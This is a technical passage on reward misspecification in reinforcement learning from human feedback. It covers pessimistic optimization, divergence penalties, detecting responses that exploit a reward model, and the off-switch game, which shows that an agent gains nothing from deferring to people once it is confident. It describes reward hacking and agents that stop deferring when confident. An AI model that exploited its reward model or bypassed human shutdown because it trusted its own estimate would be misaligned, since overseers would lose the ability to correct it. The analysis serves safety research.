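Under the first assumption, learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which rules out generalization. In a second theorem, all outcomes of one kind can share a reward, and the attainability of the whole kind replaces *a*. If the agent could achieve "the grid stays up and nobody is harmed" in half of all environments, the minimum in the example would fall to 4.7 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalization is unlikely to help this much, but they assume that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable.

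They also suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, but the bracket counts the bits needed to find an acceptable outcome, not to describe a particular one in full. At V = 0.5, it would reach one terabyte only if q were about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. The theorem shows how a small proxy could fail, but the size of the requirement depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

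### Pessimism and familiar behavior

One response is to choose the policy with the highest plausible lower limit on its value, rather than the highest estimated value. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) call this pessimistic maximum likelihood in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Let b(π) be an upper limit on the error in the estimated value of policy π, valid for all policies at once. The lower limit is then the estimated value minus b(π).

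1. The true value of the chosen policy is at least its estimate minus b.
2. By the way it was chosen, this is at least the estimate minus b for the best policy.
3. The best policy's estimate is at most b(best) below its true value. The loss is therefore at most 2·b(best).

The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the best policy, but not every alternative. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which maximizing the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many labels the developer has. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

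Their b(π) has the same form as the delta-method standard error, with a worst-case constant in place of p(1 − p). In the example with ten unfamiliar responses, subtracting two standard errors from each score cuts the chance of picking an unfamiliar response from 62% to about 1%.

An ordinary confidence limit leaves too little margin for a response chosen because it scored highest. With 1,000 independent scores, a 95% lower limit that holds whichever response wins has to subtract 3.9 standard errors instead of 1.6. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* avoids this problem by bounding the error in the weights, which bounds the error in every policy's value. It also warns that a starting policy can cover some responses badly even if it gives every response some probability, because rare responses appear in few comparisons.

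For large networks, computing b(π) exactly is usually impractical, so developers keep the policy close to familiar behavior. Zhu and colleagues see their theory as justifying this practice. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the usual penalty on divergence from the original policy acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

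In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead measure distance in the reward model's internal representation. Across four language models and 15 data sets, responses that exploited the reward model were outliers in this representation compared with the original model's outputs. The researchers prove that penalizing this distance is equivalent to pessimistic optimization in the same representation, and argue that it restricts the policy less than the usual penalty, which applies to each token.

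Fisher information gives a minimum error for a response's estimated reward, and this minimum grows with the response's distance from the original model's average output. Suppose annotators compare random pairs of that model's outputs and split almost evenly. If a response is at distance D from the average output, measured in standard deviations that account for correlations between features, the standard error of its reward relative to that average is at least D·√(2/n), where n is the number of labels. With 4,096 features and 100,000 labels, a typical output has D = 64, so its standard error is at least 0.29. At four times that distance, the standard error is at least 1.1.

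### Asking and deferring

An agent can also remain uncertain about the reward and let people resolve that uncertainty. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. In this framework, a person and a machine pursue the same reward function but only the person knows it, so the machine has a reason to watch the person and ask questions.

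"The Off-Switch Game" applies this idea to shutdown. An agent can take an action worth U to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. A person who knows U allows the action only if U is positive. Letting the person decide is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the better of the other two choices.

Suppose the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 0.5. The last column assumes the person allows the action with Bradley–Terry probability 1/(1 + exp(−U)).

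| Standard deviation of the belief | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Value of deferring to a person who sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

An agent benefits from deferring to a person only while it is uncertain. Once it is confident, it gains almost nothing by asking, and it does worse by asking if the person makes mistakes.

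Asking questions could greatly reduce the information that a proxy needs. In the simple case with a million groups of outcomes, an agent that first learned which group it could reach would need guidance only about that group, so the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues list such questions as a possible remedy but leave open when asking them would prevent catastrophe.

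### Confidence in a wrong model

Pessimism and deference both depend on an estimate of uncertainty, which is only as reliable as the model used to compute it. In Xing's three-item example, the pseudo-true reward ranks B above A, although A is better. With 10,000 labels on each pair, a penalty of two standard errors would be only 0.03, and the agent would expect almost no benefit from asking, so it would confidently choose B.

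One reply is to use a broader model of human error. An agent that allows for uneven attention stays uncertain about the rewards and can guard against the worst rewards compatible with the data. But a model that allowed for every possible human mistake would leave the agent as uncertain after any number of answers as it was at the start.

A developer can also test predictions on the responses that optimization produces. In the example with 1,000 equal responses, the reward model predicts that annotators will prefer winners to typical responses 79% of the time. If the developer repeats the selection for 100 prompts and collects one new label comparing each winner with a typical response, about 50 of the labels will favor the winner. The standard error is 5 percentage points, so the gap from the predicted 79% would be obvious. This test can't detect errors that the annotators share, because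 a charming but false answer would win the new comparisons too.

The remaining reply is to limit the agent in ways that do not depend on its confidence, such as a cap on divergence or an off switch that works whatever the agent believes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing even a barely informative proxy can improve on uninformed behavior if the optimization is weak enough, but the theorem does not specify how weak. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget that grows in proportion to log(pM), but this rule requires the developer to estimate p and assumes that the labels reflect the true reward.
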